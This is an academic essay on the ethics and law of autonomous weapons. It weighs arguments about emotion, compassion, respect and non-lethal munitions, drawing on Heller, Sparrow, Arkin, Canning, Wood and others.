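In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would inherently lack human qualities that act as checks on the killing of civilians, including the ability to read other people. According to a passage quoted in Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), soldiers tell civilians from fighters partly by judging their intentions. One way to do this is to understand a person's emotional state, which the report claimed requires having emotions oneself. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello,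 whom Heller also quotes, add that a robot unable to tell fear from anger would struggle to work out what anybody intended. For example, a man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from something behind him.

Heller, a professor of international law who defends autonomous weapons, replies that the lawfulness of an attack rarely depends on what the target is feeling. Soldiers may attack a man in enemy uniform whatever his mood, and recognising a uniform takes no insight into his mind. This is a good answer for wars between regular armies, but it is of little help at the checkpoint. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on unlawful killings, noted that fighters in insurgencies can often be identified only by their conduct. He cited experts who thought that machines' inability to interpret intentions and emotions would be a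 serious obstacle in such wars.

Still, a machine could recognise fear without feeling it. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn to tell when a patient has one, and software might likewise learn the outward signs of panic. The point about attention is harder to answer, because a list of signs helps only someone who already knows to look for them. But emotion can also misdirect attention, as when a frightened guard mistakes a stick for a rifle. So the point about attention supports having the right feelings at the right time, which is again a matter of good character. Laboratory experiments, discussed later, test how badly people judge when their emotions are impaired.

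### Compassion and the reluctance to kill

Heyns told the United Nations that people have built-in constraints against using force, chiefly their aversion to getting killed, losing people they love and having to kill. He thought distance weakens all three, so governments that can send robots might go to war more readily. This is a serious worry, but it concerns the decision to fight rather than the choice of a target, and it also applies to weapons that humans aim from far away.

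Compassion might keep a soldier from committing a crime, as when he refuses an order to shoot villagers, or lead him to spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill. Heyns had both kinds of restraint in mind when he wrote that soldiers bring a capacity for depravity to war but can also show "some measure of grace and compassion". He feared that machines built to meet the minimum legal standard would never do more than it requires.

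Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 report that compassion keeps soldiers from committing crimes, calling it "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". Heller disputes this, citing an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion for civilians does not help someone whom a soldier mistakes for an enemy. He also cites a monitoring project that listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and infers that soldiers carry out illegal orders far more often than they disobey them.

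Neither figure is conclusive. If pity helps soldiers notice things, it may prevent some misidentifications, though fear probably causes others. And we can't tell from a count of massacres how many more there would have been without compassion, because when soldiers quietly refuse to carry out an order, there are usually no deaths to record.

Heller points out that the law of war does not require soldiers to spare a lawful target. It already protects enemy combatants who are surrendering, captured or too badly wounded to fight, and it allows soldiers to attack other combatants at any time. Critics who use "illegitimate" to mean "unlawful" therefore cannot base their objection on a machine's inability to show this kind of mercy.

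Mercy can also endanger the side that shows it. In one of the "naked soldier" cases, at Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten that he was exposed. They argued over whether to shoot him and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have murdered prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often showed such mercy would lose.

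The German might equally have deserted the next day, so speculating about his later life does not help either side. The sergeant's complaint is a better argument, but it shows only that mercy has drawbacks. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller is answering, accepts that soldiers should not always show mercy and wants only to keep them free not to shoot. His position is modest and attractive, but if sparing the German was optional, shooting him would have been permissible, and it is hard to see how lacking an optional kindness could make the choice of a target illegitimate.

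### Arkin's governor and his guilt mechanism

Ronald Arkin thinks emotion does more harm than good in war. Soldiers who have just lost a friend take revenge on whoever is nearest, and frightened soldiers shoot first. According to *Robots and respect*, he expects machines to behave better partly because they would feel neither fear nor anger. They could also take greater risks to confirm a target, since an army can accept losing a robot. For example, a robot facing an unknown figure could move closer and fire only if the figure fired first. Heyns partly agreed. He told the United Nations that robots would not typically act out of revenge, panic or spite, and that they do not rape.

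Taking away anger does not supply restraint, however, so Arkin designed two mechanisms to provide it. He set them out in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers. He named the *ethical governor* after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. It comes between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and works roughly as follows:

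1. The control software proposes to engage a target. The governor turns the sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is a tank" or "the target is inside the permitted area".
2. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
3. It then looks for an instruction that positively requires the attack, such as an order to destroy tanks in that area. If there is none, the weapon stays silent even though nothing forbids it to fire.
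4. It estimates the civilian harm that each available weapon and aiming point would cause, and searches for a combination that would do the job with as little harm as possible. If every combination would cause harm out of proportion to the target's military value, the governor blocks the attack.
5. If the proposal passes every check, the governor releases the weapon.

The guilt mechanism belongs to a separate component, the *ethical adaptor*, which responds to what happens after the weapon fires:

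1. The system stores its forecast of the harm the attack will do.
2. After the attack, it compares the forecast with the harm it observes.
3. If civilians have suffered more than it predicted, a number standing for guilt goes up.
4. When the number passes a set threshold, the system disables a class of weapons. Higher thresholds disable further classes, until the robot cannot fire at all.
5. The number never goes down during a mission.

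Suppose an armed drone loses the use of its bombs at 20 points of guilt, its missiles at 50 and its gun at 100, and adds 15 points for each civilian it did not expect to hurt. It bombs a truck, expecting to hurt no civilians, and then detects two injured farmers. Its score rises to 30, so it has no more bombs to use on that mission. If a missile then injures two more people unexpectedly, the score reaches 60 and only the gun is left. (The numbers are invented, but the sequence follows Arkin's design.)

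This reproduces one useful effect of guilt, which is to make people more careful after they have done harm. But it works only when the sensors register the harm, so a family buried in a cellar would add nothing to the drone's score. Civilian deaths that the forecast had already included would add nothing either, although a pilot might grieve over them for the rest of her life. Human guilt also has effects outside the mission, leading people to confess, to testify against their superiors and to refuse to serve again.

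The governor has the same weakness as the sentry at the depot, because it can only check what its software reports.

Sparrow also objects to Arkin's view that it would be ethical to deploy a robot that obeys the law at least as well as soldiers typically do. A soldier who has deliberately killed civilians can't excuse himself by saying that soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants. We expect him to kill none deliberately, because he can always choose not to. Sparrow argues that sending in a machine that is bound to hit some civilians is defensible only if the number of dead is all that counts. That seems too strong, because somebody can care about respect and still think that a large enough reduction in civilian deaths would outweigh it. Sparrow accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for the machines.

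### Killing without passion

Arkin's diagnosis fits a massacre by enraged soldiers better than one that officials planned at their desks. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), argue that many of the worst killings have been systematic and cold. The organisers sorted people into categories and then dealt with each category by procedure.

In the Boer War, British columns swept the country in drives that resembled a sporting shoot, and measured their success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. The Nazi camps marked prisoners by type with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara managed the war using statistics, and the count of enemy dead became the measure of progress. Americans came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose dark clothing as a possible enemy, and an army medic recalled that the body count gave soldiers an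 incentive to kill. Renic and Schwarz also discuss American drone strikes, where an intelligence source said that analysts stopped using their targets' names. They say clearly that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide, and that they are interested in the process.

To explain how ordinary people take part, they turn to the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken moral restraint:

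- *Authorisation*: a superior approves the violence, so the people who carry it out stop judging it for themselves.
- *Routinisation*: procedure breaks the work into small tasks, so the moral question seldom comes up.
- *Dehumanisation*: the victims lose their standing as human beings in the eyes of the killers, who may lose some of their own humanity too.

Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would strengthen all three. Operators would defer to software that seemed cleverer than they were. Designers, programmers and officers would each bear only a small share of the responsibility. An image classifier represents a person as an array of pixels with a probability.

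The history supports part of this argument. Kelman's processes work by wearing down inhibitions, which suggests that those inhibitions had been holding people back. Machines have no inhibitions, so if a government defined the enemy as anyone in a conical hat, its soldiers might eventually go along with the order, but its machines would carry it out from the first day.

But human beings with ordinary feelings did the killing in all these cases, so emotion was not enough to stop it. The cases also cannot show how often systematic procedures lead to atrocity, because Renic and Schwarz chose examples in which they had. Lists of protected hospitals and much of the law of war are systematic too, and Renic and Schwarz accept that systems are not inherently harmful. Arkin is probably right that a machine would not commit the crimes of a vengeful platoon, but it doesn't follow that it would behave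 decently when carrying out a calculated policy of murder.

### Respect for the person attacked

In his United Nations report, Heyns asked whether it was inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, however accurately they did it. He thought that a human being should make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death.

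Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn made a similar argument in "The Morality of Autonomous Robots" (2013). Heller quotes them as saying that a trap may catch a mouse, but a human being deserves more dignity, and a robot is only a very advanced mousetrap. They also held that honour requires people to risk sacrifice, so nobody acts with honour when there is no human in the loop.

The weakest part of this view is the demand that soldiers accept risk. A sniper or a bomber crew may run almost no risk from the people they kill, so the demand would condemn much of modern warfare as well as robots. Heller adds that meeting it would get soldiers killed for no purpose. Johnson and Axinn's better argument is that dishonourable conduct can make an enemy hate a country so much that peace becomes impossible for years. But soldiers can avoid such conduct by obeying the law and treating people humanely, without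 putting their own lives in danger.

Sparrow gives a fuller account of respect in *Robots and respect*, starting from an essay by Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, we must aim at him as a subject, in a way he could recognise as directed at him. Soldiers do this when they ask whether somebody is a combatant before they shoot, because they acknowledge that he might have a right to be left alone. When a machine launches the attack, no one seems to stand in this relationship to the target, and in a sense nobody has decided that this particular person should die.

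Sparrow then questions his own argument, which works only if the robot does the killing. A robot that is not a moral agent looks more like a tool, in which case the relationship is between the target and the officer who sent the robot. She may not know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and Sparrow accepts that such ignorance does not rule out respect. He adds that the comparison may also make people more uneasy about cruise missiles and landmines. He also points out that anyone who praises a robot for making complex decisions will find it awkward to call it a mere tool.

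Sparrow therefore relies instead on what using a robot expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the person. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is more fundamental than custom. Similarly, insulting people is wrong even though the words that offend differ from place to place. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt, because people widely see it as treating the victim like vermin. Whether sending a robot that only stuns expresses the same contempt is a separate question. He rejects the objection that a missile does the same damage whether a robot or a pilot launches it. If the robot is the officer's tool, it is part of the weapon she kills with, and the choice of weapon can itself be an insult.

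Sparrow admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics might like, though he still considers it strong enough to justify a treaty. His evidence of public opinion is a survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. But people can be hostile for many reasons. Some may expect the robots to malfunction, and their objection would fade if the robots proved reliable.

### Heller's charge and the reply

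Heller objects to all these arguments because he thinks critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and then acts as he has decided. Research on bias and stress suggests that few people are like this, especially under fire. Heller concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution", and that machines will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

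He makes the same complaint about dignity. The people under a bomber at 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as they would be to a robot, and they cannot tell whether a human or a machine dropped the bomb. Some might even prefer the machine, because they would be spared the anguish of begging for mercy from someone who could grant it but refuses, and they would know that their killer did not hate them for their race or religion.

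Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply on behalf of the critics in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Both are members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against such weapons. They say that no critic they know of relies on soldiers being good, or even mostly good. Their main concern is that a machine does not understand what a human life is worth or what a violent death is like. They add that the law of war was made by and for flawed people, so human failings do not show that machines should take over.

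Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of idealising machines. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted pictures of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a detector that could identify weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty. They trace the second figure to a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. They call the belief that machines will one day outdo soldiers morally "an article of faith".

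Both sides are partly right. Heyns said only that humans "at least might" have compassion and intuition, which is not a romantic view of soldiers. Heller's complaint does not affect the argument from respect, which does not depend on how soldiers behave on average. It does affect the argument from restraint, because anyone who calls compassion a key safeguard needs some view about how often it works. Schwarz and Renic are too quick to say that nothing depends on how often it works. They are right that a promotional video is poor evidence about war, but doubts about today's machines don't show that no machine could ever do better.

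Proponents of this argument cite Maven, an American targeting system that let operators approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, with little to do but accept one after another. The operators could feel pity and knew what death was, but at less than a minute per target, that can't have made much difference. The example is good evidence against rushed human approval, but it weakens any argument that relies on the mere presence of a human.

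### A soldier who feels nothing

Suppose a head injury has left a corporal without fear, pity or guilt but has not otherwise changed him. He remembers having those feelings. He still believes that civilians have a right to their lives, and he obeys the law of war for that reason. He differs from the sociopath whom Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagined, to whom moral reasons meant nothing.

He may miss things that other soldiers notice. If he misses too many, his officers should take him off guard duty because of his mistakes, not because of his lack of feeling itself. He never shoots a civilian, and he would have shot the German at Anzio, as the law allowed. If choosing a target legitimately takes emotion, then every lawful target he picks is illegitimate, which is hard to believe. The same would follow for soldiers who have gone numb after weeks of fighting.

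A critic might answer that numb soldiers keep the capacity to feel. Their pity could return at any moment, so an enemy in their sights can still hope for mercy. Heyns thought that losing this hope was the most offensive part of being killed by a machine. But the corporal's injury is permanent, so his enemies can no more hope for his pity than for a robot's.

The critic could also say that a whole army of men who felt no horror at their orders would be terrifying. It probably would be, because a cruel government would face fewer refusals. That is a reason not to build such an army, and perhaps not to build an army of robots, but it does not make each choice of target illegitimate.

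### A gun crew that never sees its target

Artillery poses the opposite problem, because the crew have normal feelings but nobody in view to direct them at. When an enemy gun fires, a radar tracks the shell and calculates where it came from. The crew fire back at those coordinates, often when nobody on their side has seen the gun or the people around it. Heller uses this case, and barrages aimed at an area rather than a particular person, to argue that armies have long killed people whom nobody individually selected.

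The crew cannot notice a limp or be moved by a face. If there is a school beside the enemy gun, they must rely on a map or a cautious officer to spare it. Their reluctance to kill may still matter if they receive coordinates in the middle of a town, but it cannot be a response to any particular person. Yet few people think this kind of return fire is illegitimate in itself.

Schwarz and Renic respond to a similar example, in which soldiers fire at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself. They argue that those soldiers may know nothing about the people they hit, but they understand what it means to kill a human being and can take responsibility for it, while a machine can do neither. This fairly describes the difference between a gunner and a robot, but the officer who activates the robot understands killing as well as any gunner does and can also take responsibility for it.

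The officer's decision covers more than the gun crew's. The crew decide to fire on one place in the next few minutes, and they have to decide again when the next coordinates arrive. An officer who leaves a sentry robot at a depot decides once about everyone who will approach it for weeks. Heyns later wrote that a human being should decide afresh each time force is used, and artillery comes much closer to this than the sentry does. So the critics still have a serious objection to robots that operate for a long time on old instructions. But the objection concerns how often people decide, and it would apply equally if the officer were as unfeeling as the corporal.

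### Whether something else could do the work of emotion

If emotion matters because it helps people notice things, a machine that noticed the same things without feeling anything would meet the requirement. A program that gave extra weight to signs of injury or distress might point a sentry's cameras at a limp as reliably as pity would draw a person's attention to it. Whether anyone can build a program that does this outside a test range is an engineering question.

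Restraint is harder to replace. A governor like Arkin's might keep a robot within the law more reliably than conscience keeps a frightened young soldier within it. Engineers could even add a rule against shooting enemies who are bathing, although enemy soldiers would soon learn to exploit it. But a soldier's compassion is useful partly because his government cannot simply delete it, though it can wear it down, as Kelman described. The governor's rules and guilt thresholds are settings controlled by the institution they are supposed to restrain. According to Heller, the most permanent rules in Arkin's design can be changed only with "two-key permission", which would stop a rogue officer but not a government whose officials agreed on the change. Arkin's substitutes therefore protect people less well from a government's bad orders than from a soldier's misconduct.

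Imitating emotion would not satisfy the claim about respect. A robot that played a recorded apology before it fired would probably strike most people as more insulting than one that stayed silent. If respect is possible here at all, it has to come from the person who sends the robot. Sparrow doubts that she can show it because of what people currently take the use of a robot to express. If those attitudes changed, his objection would be much weaker, even with the same robots.

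## Whether the objections hold when the munition is not meant to kill

The critics conclude that an unsupervised machine must not choose targets "whatever the munition", but most of the literature supporting their argument is about killing. In Ethics & International Affairs' *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare*, Sparrow sums up his subject as "machines that decide who to kill". That description would no longer fit if the sentry robot at the fuel depot carried a heat beam instead of a rifle, although the robot would still be choosing people to hurt.

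Heller distinguishes two kinds of objection. Some hold that taking a life demands something of the killer, such as psychological suffering and a willingness to risk sacrifice. Others predict that machines will break the law of war because they lack understanding and compassion. The first kind loses most of its force when the munition is not meant to kill, but the second loses much less, because the machine can still mistake a farmer for a raider.

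### What each objection loses

Heyns's objection to giving machines power over life and death has little bearing on a munition that only bruises. People already accept mild pain from simple devices, such as an electric fence around a field, without expecting them to have practical wisdom. But a fence shocks anyone who touches it, and people can see it and keep away. The robot selects which people to hurt, using a software threshold that none of them can see.

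The objection about mercy also weakens. Someone the robot has stunned may still meet a human before anything irreversible happens. Police officers may arrest a person on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict, partly because an arrest leaves time to find out the truth. A stun could work the same way if a guard came promptly to ask questions, but not if it only held the person still for a rifleman to shoot.

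Even the argument about entitlement is less certain when the munition is non-lethal. The courtroom spectator had no right to impose even a fine, but a passer-by may grab a thief's arm though he may not shoot him, so the right to use force sometimes depends on the amount of force. A critic who holds that machines are not entitled to choose targets, whatever the munition, has to explain why choosing targets is more like punishing a defendant than stopping a thief.

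The objection that robots misread scenes still holds when the munition is non-lethal. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, describes two scenes that a robot could easily misunderstand, one of children forced to carry empty rifles and one of insurgents burying their dead. Rubber bullets would not help the robot understand either scene. A child it shot would probably live, which matters enormously, but it would still have shot a frightened child.

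Non-lethal munitions can require extra judgement because their effects vary so much from person to person. The man with the walking stick cannot get out of a heat beam as quickly as a fit young raider could. A guard with a non-lethal weapon therefore has to judge both whether to use force and whether this person can bear it, and the limp that the robot overlooked matters to both questions.

Article 36, a British group that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, distinguishes targeting the wrong people from targeting people wrongly in *Targeting People* (2019). A machine targets people wrongly when no human has reasons for the particular choice, nobody can account for it, the target profile affects one group unfairly, or the process treats human beings as objects. The paper quotes a complaint that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". All of these faults can occur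 without a death. Accountability may improve somewhat when the targets survive, since they can describe what happened and claim compensation, but they may get no better explanation of why the robot chose them than the families of the dead would.

Sparrow's worry about contempt may or may not apply to non-lethal weapons. Driving people off with shocks from an unattended machine may look like herding cattle, but an army that accepts extra trouble and risk to keep its enemies alive seems to show them some respect. Public hostility to killer robots doesn't show whether people would see contempt in the use of non-lethal ones, so somebody would have to ask them.

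The table sets out how far each objection applies. "Object" means equipment such as a radar, a vehicle or a missile.

| Objection | Person, lethal munition | Person, non-lethal munition | Object, lethal munition | Object, non-lethal munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine has power over life and death | Applies | Much weaker, but some people will still die | Applies if people are inside or nearby | Applies only to accidents, such as a jammed aircraft that crashes |
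| The target cannot hope for mercy | Applies | Weaker if a human arrives before anything worse happens | Applies to a crew | Does not apply |
| The machine misreads the situation | Applies | Applies, and the machine may also misjudge how frail the person is | Weaker, because equipment is easier to recognise | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Innocent people suffer | Applies | Less harm to each person, perhaps to more people | Applies to bystanders | Applies to people who depend on the object |
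| People become data points | Applies | Applies | Applies if the object serves as a sign of who its owner is | Mostly does not apply |
| Nobody can explain the choice | Applies | Applies, though survivors can complain | Applies, with less at stake if the object is unoccupied | Applies, usually with little at stake |

Targeting objects instead of people removes more of the objections than changing the munition does. Lundgren and Wood likewise consider machines that attack only platforms less troubling and less urgent to regulate, especially when the platforms are empty. But Article 36 thinks many of the objections also apply to attacks on objects, even if such attacks may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

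### Canning's proposal to attack weapons instead of people

In 2006 John Canning, a weapons engineer at a US Navy research centre, proposed a way to use both changes at once. His slogan was that machines should target machines and men should target men. The presentation by Canning, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, starts from a practical problem. Armed robots needed an operator to approve each shot, in case they killed somebody by accident, which made large numbers of them too expensive and too slow. He thought the operator could step back if the robots attacked only weapons. Put in order, his plan works roughly like this:

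1. The robot searches for weapons with radar, infrared and ordinary cameras, and identifies what it finds.
2. It warns the enemy that it is about to attack his weapon, for instance through a long-range loudspeaker, and gives him a chance to abandon it.
3. If he keeps hold of it, the robot drives him away with non-lethal means such as Active Denial, the American heat beam.
4. It then destroys the weapon with a gun, a missile or directed energy.
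5. If commanders need to attack a person, for example to disable an enemy headquarters, a human operator takes control. A setting that Canning called "Dial-a-Level" switches the robot between the two modes.
6. The robot records its sensor data throughout, so that its owners have evidence if an enemy tricks it into killing someone.

The plan is stricter than the law of war requires. Canning quotes a US Air Force lawyer who says that soldiers may aim at a gunman or at his gun, and that "legally there's no difference". For armed robots, however, Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, report that Navy lawyers would require a human in the loop if the targets were people. The lawyers might allow a robot to act autonomously against weapons (the "bow" or the "arrow"), provided it did not target the person using them (the "archer").

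Canning found several weapons that already fitted this pattern. The Captor mine listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo. The Aegis system on American warships has a setting that lets it handle an air attack from first detection to the decision to fire again. Patriot missile batteries can also run without human intervention. Canning wrote that "people may still die", but as a secondary consequence of attacking the weapon.

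These precedents support attacks on things that are large, distinctive and usually some distance from civilians, but none involves targeting a rifle that someone is holding. Canning also contrasts anti-tank mines, which remain widely accepted, with anti-personnel mines, which most countries have given up. But he says the essential problem with anti-personnel mines is that they stay deadly for decades. A robot that targeted people would not necessarily have that problem.

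Canning and Dabringer later distinguished weapons an enemy carries from weapons he rides. A robot can wreck a warship's steering (a "mobility kill") or put a hole through a tank's gun barrel (a "mission kill") rather than sink the ship or burn out the tank, and the crew may survive. They accept that some of the crew may still die, since the crew are lawful targets. For carried weapons, Canning describes a "dream machine" that walks up to an enemy soldier, takes his rifle, saws it in half with a diamond-tipped blade and hands back the pieces.

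### Where the proposal meets the objections

The dream machine would address many of the critics' worries. If it encountered Sharkey's child with the empty rifle, it would saw up the rifle and the child could go home. The mourning insurgents would lose their guns and finish the burial. The machine would understand neither scene, but that would do little harm. Judging whether an object is a rifle also takes less practical wisdom than judging whether its owner is hostile, because the question is much narrower.

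The machine Canning actually outlined in 2006 is rougher. In step 3 it points a heat beam at a person, and so engages a person, even if its software lists the rifle as the target. If the man still won't let go of the rifle, step 4 may kill him. In Canning's summary, the enemy chooses between "abandoning his weapon and living, or continue using it, and dying". His slide on protecting the robots recommends that they "kill the source" of incoming fire, on the grounds that whoever is shooting has already shown hostile intent. When the source is a man with a rifle, it is hard to see how the robot could do this without targeting the archer.

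Sparrow criticised the plan in *Building a Better WarBot*. In some places men carry AK-47s by custom, so carrying a rifle does not show that a man is an insurgent. A robot that attacks a mortar in a hospital car park may identify the weapon correctly and still kill far too many patients. Recognising a weapon is therefore not enough to satisfy the requirements of distinction and proportionality. Even the gentlest version of the plan does not fully solve the first problem, because a tribesman who loses his rifle to a robot may have to face armed neighbours without it.

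At the depot, the robot had classified a walking stick as a probable rifle. Under Canning's plan, it would have told the man to drop the stick, and he was probably too deaf from the shelling to hear. It would then have hurt him with the heat beam for failing to run. Canning and Dabringer object that Arkin's ethical governor would almost certainly contain software faults on delivery, and that nobody could know when the last one had been fixed, but the same is true of software that recognises rifles.

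The proposal works best for weapons that people ride or leave unattended, because the robot can aim at the machine itself. When people carry their weapons, the proposal mostly changes what the target is called. It leaves one important decision to humans, since an operator must approve any attack intended to hit a person, but the robot can still hurt or kill people while attacking their weapons.

### Wood's case against lethal design

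Canning restricted what machines aim at. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020), would restrict how hard they hit. He is the Nathan Wood who later wrote with Lundgren and with Rebera, and his method is to grant the other side's claims and turn them against it:

1. Grant that robots aim better than soldiers, weigh evidence faster, feel no anger and can take risks to be sure of a target.
2. An army wins battles by making enemies unable to fight, which need not mean killing them. In military usage, a wounded soldier who is out of action is a casualty too.
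3. Robots this capable could usually disable enemies without killing them.
4. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and deaths that bring no military advantage are unnecessary.
5. So it would be wrong, and probably unlawful, to design such robots to kill.

Wood supports the fourth step with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets on the grounds that disabling enemy soldiers is enough for victory. He also cites a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned, which proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if it kills more than 25 per cent of its victims in the field or more than 5 per cent in hospital. A robot that never missed and always aimed at the head would far exceed both limits.

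Wood admits that the principle of necessity would not forbid lethal robots if they won more often than non-lethal ones. But the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. He therefore thinks governments must first show that the killing brings a real advantage, and then that the machine has to make the lethal choice itself. Otherwise it could use non-lethal force on its own and ask a human for permission to kill.

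Wood also considers a compromise in which the robot uses the minimum force necessary, lethal or not. He rejects it because working out the minimum takes moral and legal judgement that machines lack. His reason fits the critics' first premise well. But deciding whom to shoot in the knee also takes judgement, and his robot would make that decision alone.

Wood's own example is a shot to the knee, which is far from the usual meaning of "non-lethal". He wants robots to fire ordinary bullets at the limbs or lower torso, and he accepts that some victims will die. Under American policy, non-lethal weapons are meant to have relatively reversible effects, so these bullets would not qualify. The rules Wood cites restrict weapons, and he agrees that they don't require human soldiers to aim for the legs. If a soldier and a robot fire the same rifle with the same ammunition, they differ only in where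 they aim. To apply the rules to the robot's aim, Wood must therefore treat its aiming software as part of the weapon, which is reasonable, but governments could dispute it.

His safeguard also has a gap, because he would let a human give "blanket permissions" for a robot to use whatever force it determines to be appropriate, to avoid delays in fast combat. An officer could give that permission in the morning and be asleep when the robot acted on it. The safeguard would then be no better than any other limit a commander sets in advance.

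Most of Wood's argument still holds despite these difficulties. If an army is going to deploy an unsupervised machine anyway, and a milder munition would work equally well, the deadlier one is hard to defend. He makes the case most strongly for wars against insurgents, where the robot is most likely to hit civilians by mistake and should therefore use non-lethal force by default.

### Milder force, used sooner

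That default assumes the robot would shoot the same people with either munition, but it might well shoot more people with the milder one. In *Predators or Plowshares* (2009), Sparrow warns that robotic weapons may make it politically easier to go to war by encouraging the illusion that nobody will get hurt. An officer who sets a robot's threshold could reason in the same way. The record of non-lethal weapons in use, discussed later, shows whether police and soldiers have done so.

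Some extra readiness to fire is rational. Let *p* be the probability that a person is hostile, *B* the harm the robot prevents by stopping a hostile person, and *C* the harm it does by firing on a peaceful one. Firing does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, using invented values, that *B* is 10 and wrongly killing someone counts as 90. The robot should then fire only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the target is hostile. If wrongly stunning someone counts as 10, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. An officer who thinks a stun hardly matters might enter 1, and the robot would fire at anyone with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being hostile. The threshold therefore depends almost entirely on how seriously the officer takes the pain of innocent people.

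Article 36 points to another way standards can slip. Armies may make a robot safer by clearing people out of the area where it operates. Anyone who then enters may have to prove he is not a target, although the law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. A milder munition could make this shift easier to accept, because blaming people for entering the area seems more tolerable when they are bruised than when they are dead.

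In a larger example with invented figures, a thousand people approach a guarded site, and 10 of them are hostile. One army has installed a cautious robot with lethal ammunition, and another has installed a non-lethal robot that fires more readily.

| | Cautious lethal robot | Readier non-lethal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful people who approach | 990 | 990 |
| Share it wrongly engages | 2% | 10% |
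| Number it wrongly engages | About 20 | 99 |
| Share of those who die | 80% | 1% |
| Peaceful people killed | About 16 | About 1 |
| Peaceful people hit who survive | About 4 | About 98 |

Deaths cannot be the only thing that matters when comparing the two robots. Judged by deaths alone, the non-lethal robot is much better than the lethal one, and it would still be better if it fired at all 990 peaceful people and killed about 10 of them. But most people would think that something had gone badly wrong at a site where a machine shot everybody.

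Someone who counts only wrongful engagements will prefer the lethal robot, which commits about a fifth as many. This view seems even harder to accept, since it treats a bruise and a death as equal wrongs. A more sensible view gives each non-fatal injury some fraction of the weight of a death. If survivors' injuries count equally under both systems, the two robots are equally bad when that fraction is about 0.16. So the non-lethal robot is better unless six or seven such injuries are as bad as one death. Few people would say that of brief pain from a heat beam, though some might say it of lost eyes.

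A peaceful visitor choosing between the two robots before setting out would very probably prefer the non-lethal one. It gives her a 10 per cent chance of being hit and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, while the lethal robot gives her a 2 per cent chance of being shot and a 1.6 per cent chance of dying. She might hesitate if she knew that the non-lethal robot's errors were not random, because a robot that mistakes walking sticks for rifles will hit the same man with a stick every time he passes.

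The objection about data points does not clearly show which robot is worse. Both robots scan and classify all 1,000 people, including those who walk past unharmed. If classifying people is itself wrong, the robots are equally bad. If the wrong is instead hurting someone because of a classification, the non-lethal robot commits it more often. A critic who takes this second view could still admit that the lethal robot is worse overall, because dying is worse than being wronged in this way and surviving.

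The non-lethal robot would kill as many peaceful people as the lethal one if 16 per cent of its victims died instead of 1 per cent, or if armies felt free to put such robots in front of 16 times as many crowds. In the second case, the non-lethal robots would hit about 1,600 peaceful people, compared with 20 for the lethal one. In terms of deaths, it is therefore more dangerous for armies to install the robots everywhere than for a robot to fire more readily in a single encounter.

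An army doesn't have to choose between these two robots. A non-lethal robot as cautious as the lethal one would wrongly engage about 20 people and would probably kill none of them. The worry that armies would use non-lethal robots more readily is a reason to control the threshold and the number of deployments, but not a reason to give the robot a deadlier weapon.

### Non-lethal does not mean lawful

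An army that filled its sentry robots with tear gas could still break the law. According to Canning, American weapons reviews assess whether a weapon causes needless suffering, whether its users can direct it at lawful targets, and whether a specific treaty or domestic law prohibits it. Tear gas might pass the first test but fail the third, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot control agents as a method of warfare. Tear gas falls under this ban partly because of the temporary effects that make it non-lethal. The treaty defines riot control agents as chemicals that rapidly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that wear off soon after exposure ends.

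The ban has two main justifications. Soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot easily tell tear gas from nerve gas, and may retaliate with something worse. Armies have also used tear gas to help them kill, as when American forces in Vietnam drove enemy fighters out of bunkers and tunnels. The treaty still allows riot control agents for law enforcement. The United States reads the ban narrowly, and a 1975 presidential order permits some defensive uses in war, such as controlling rioting prisoners.

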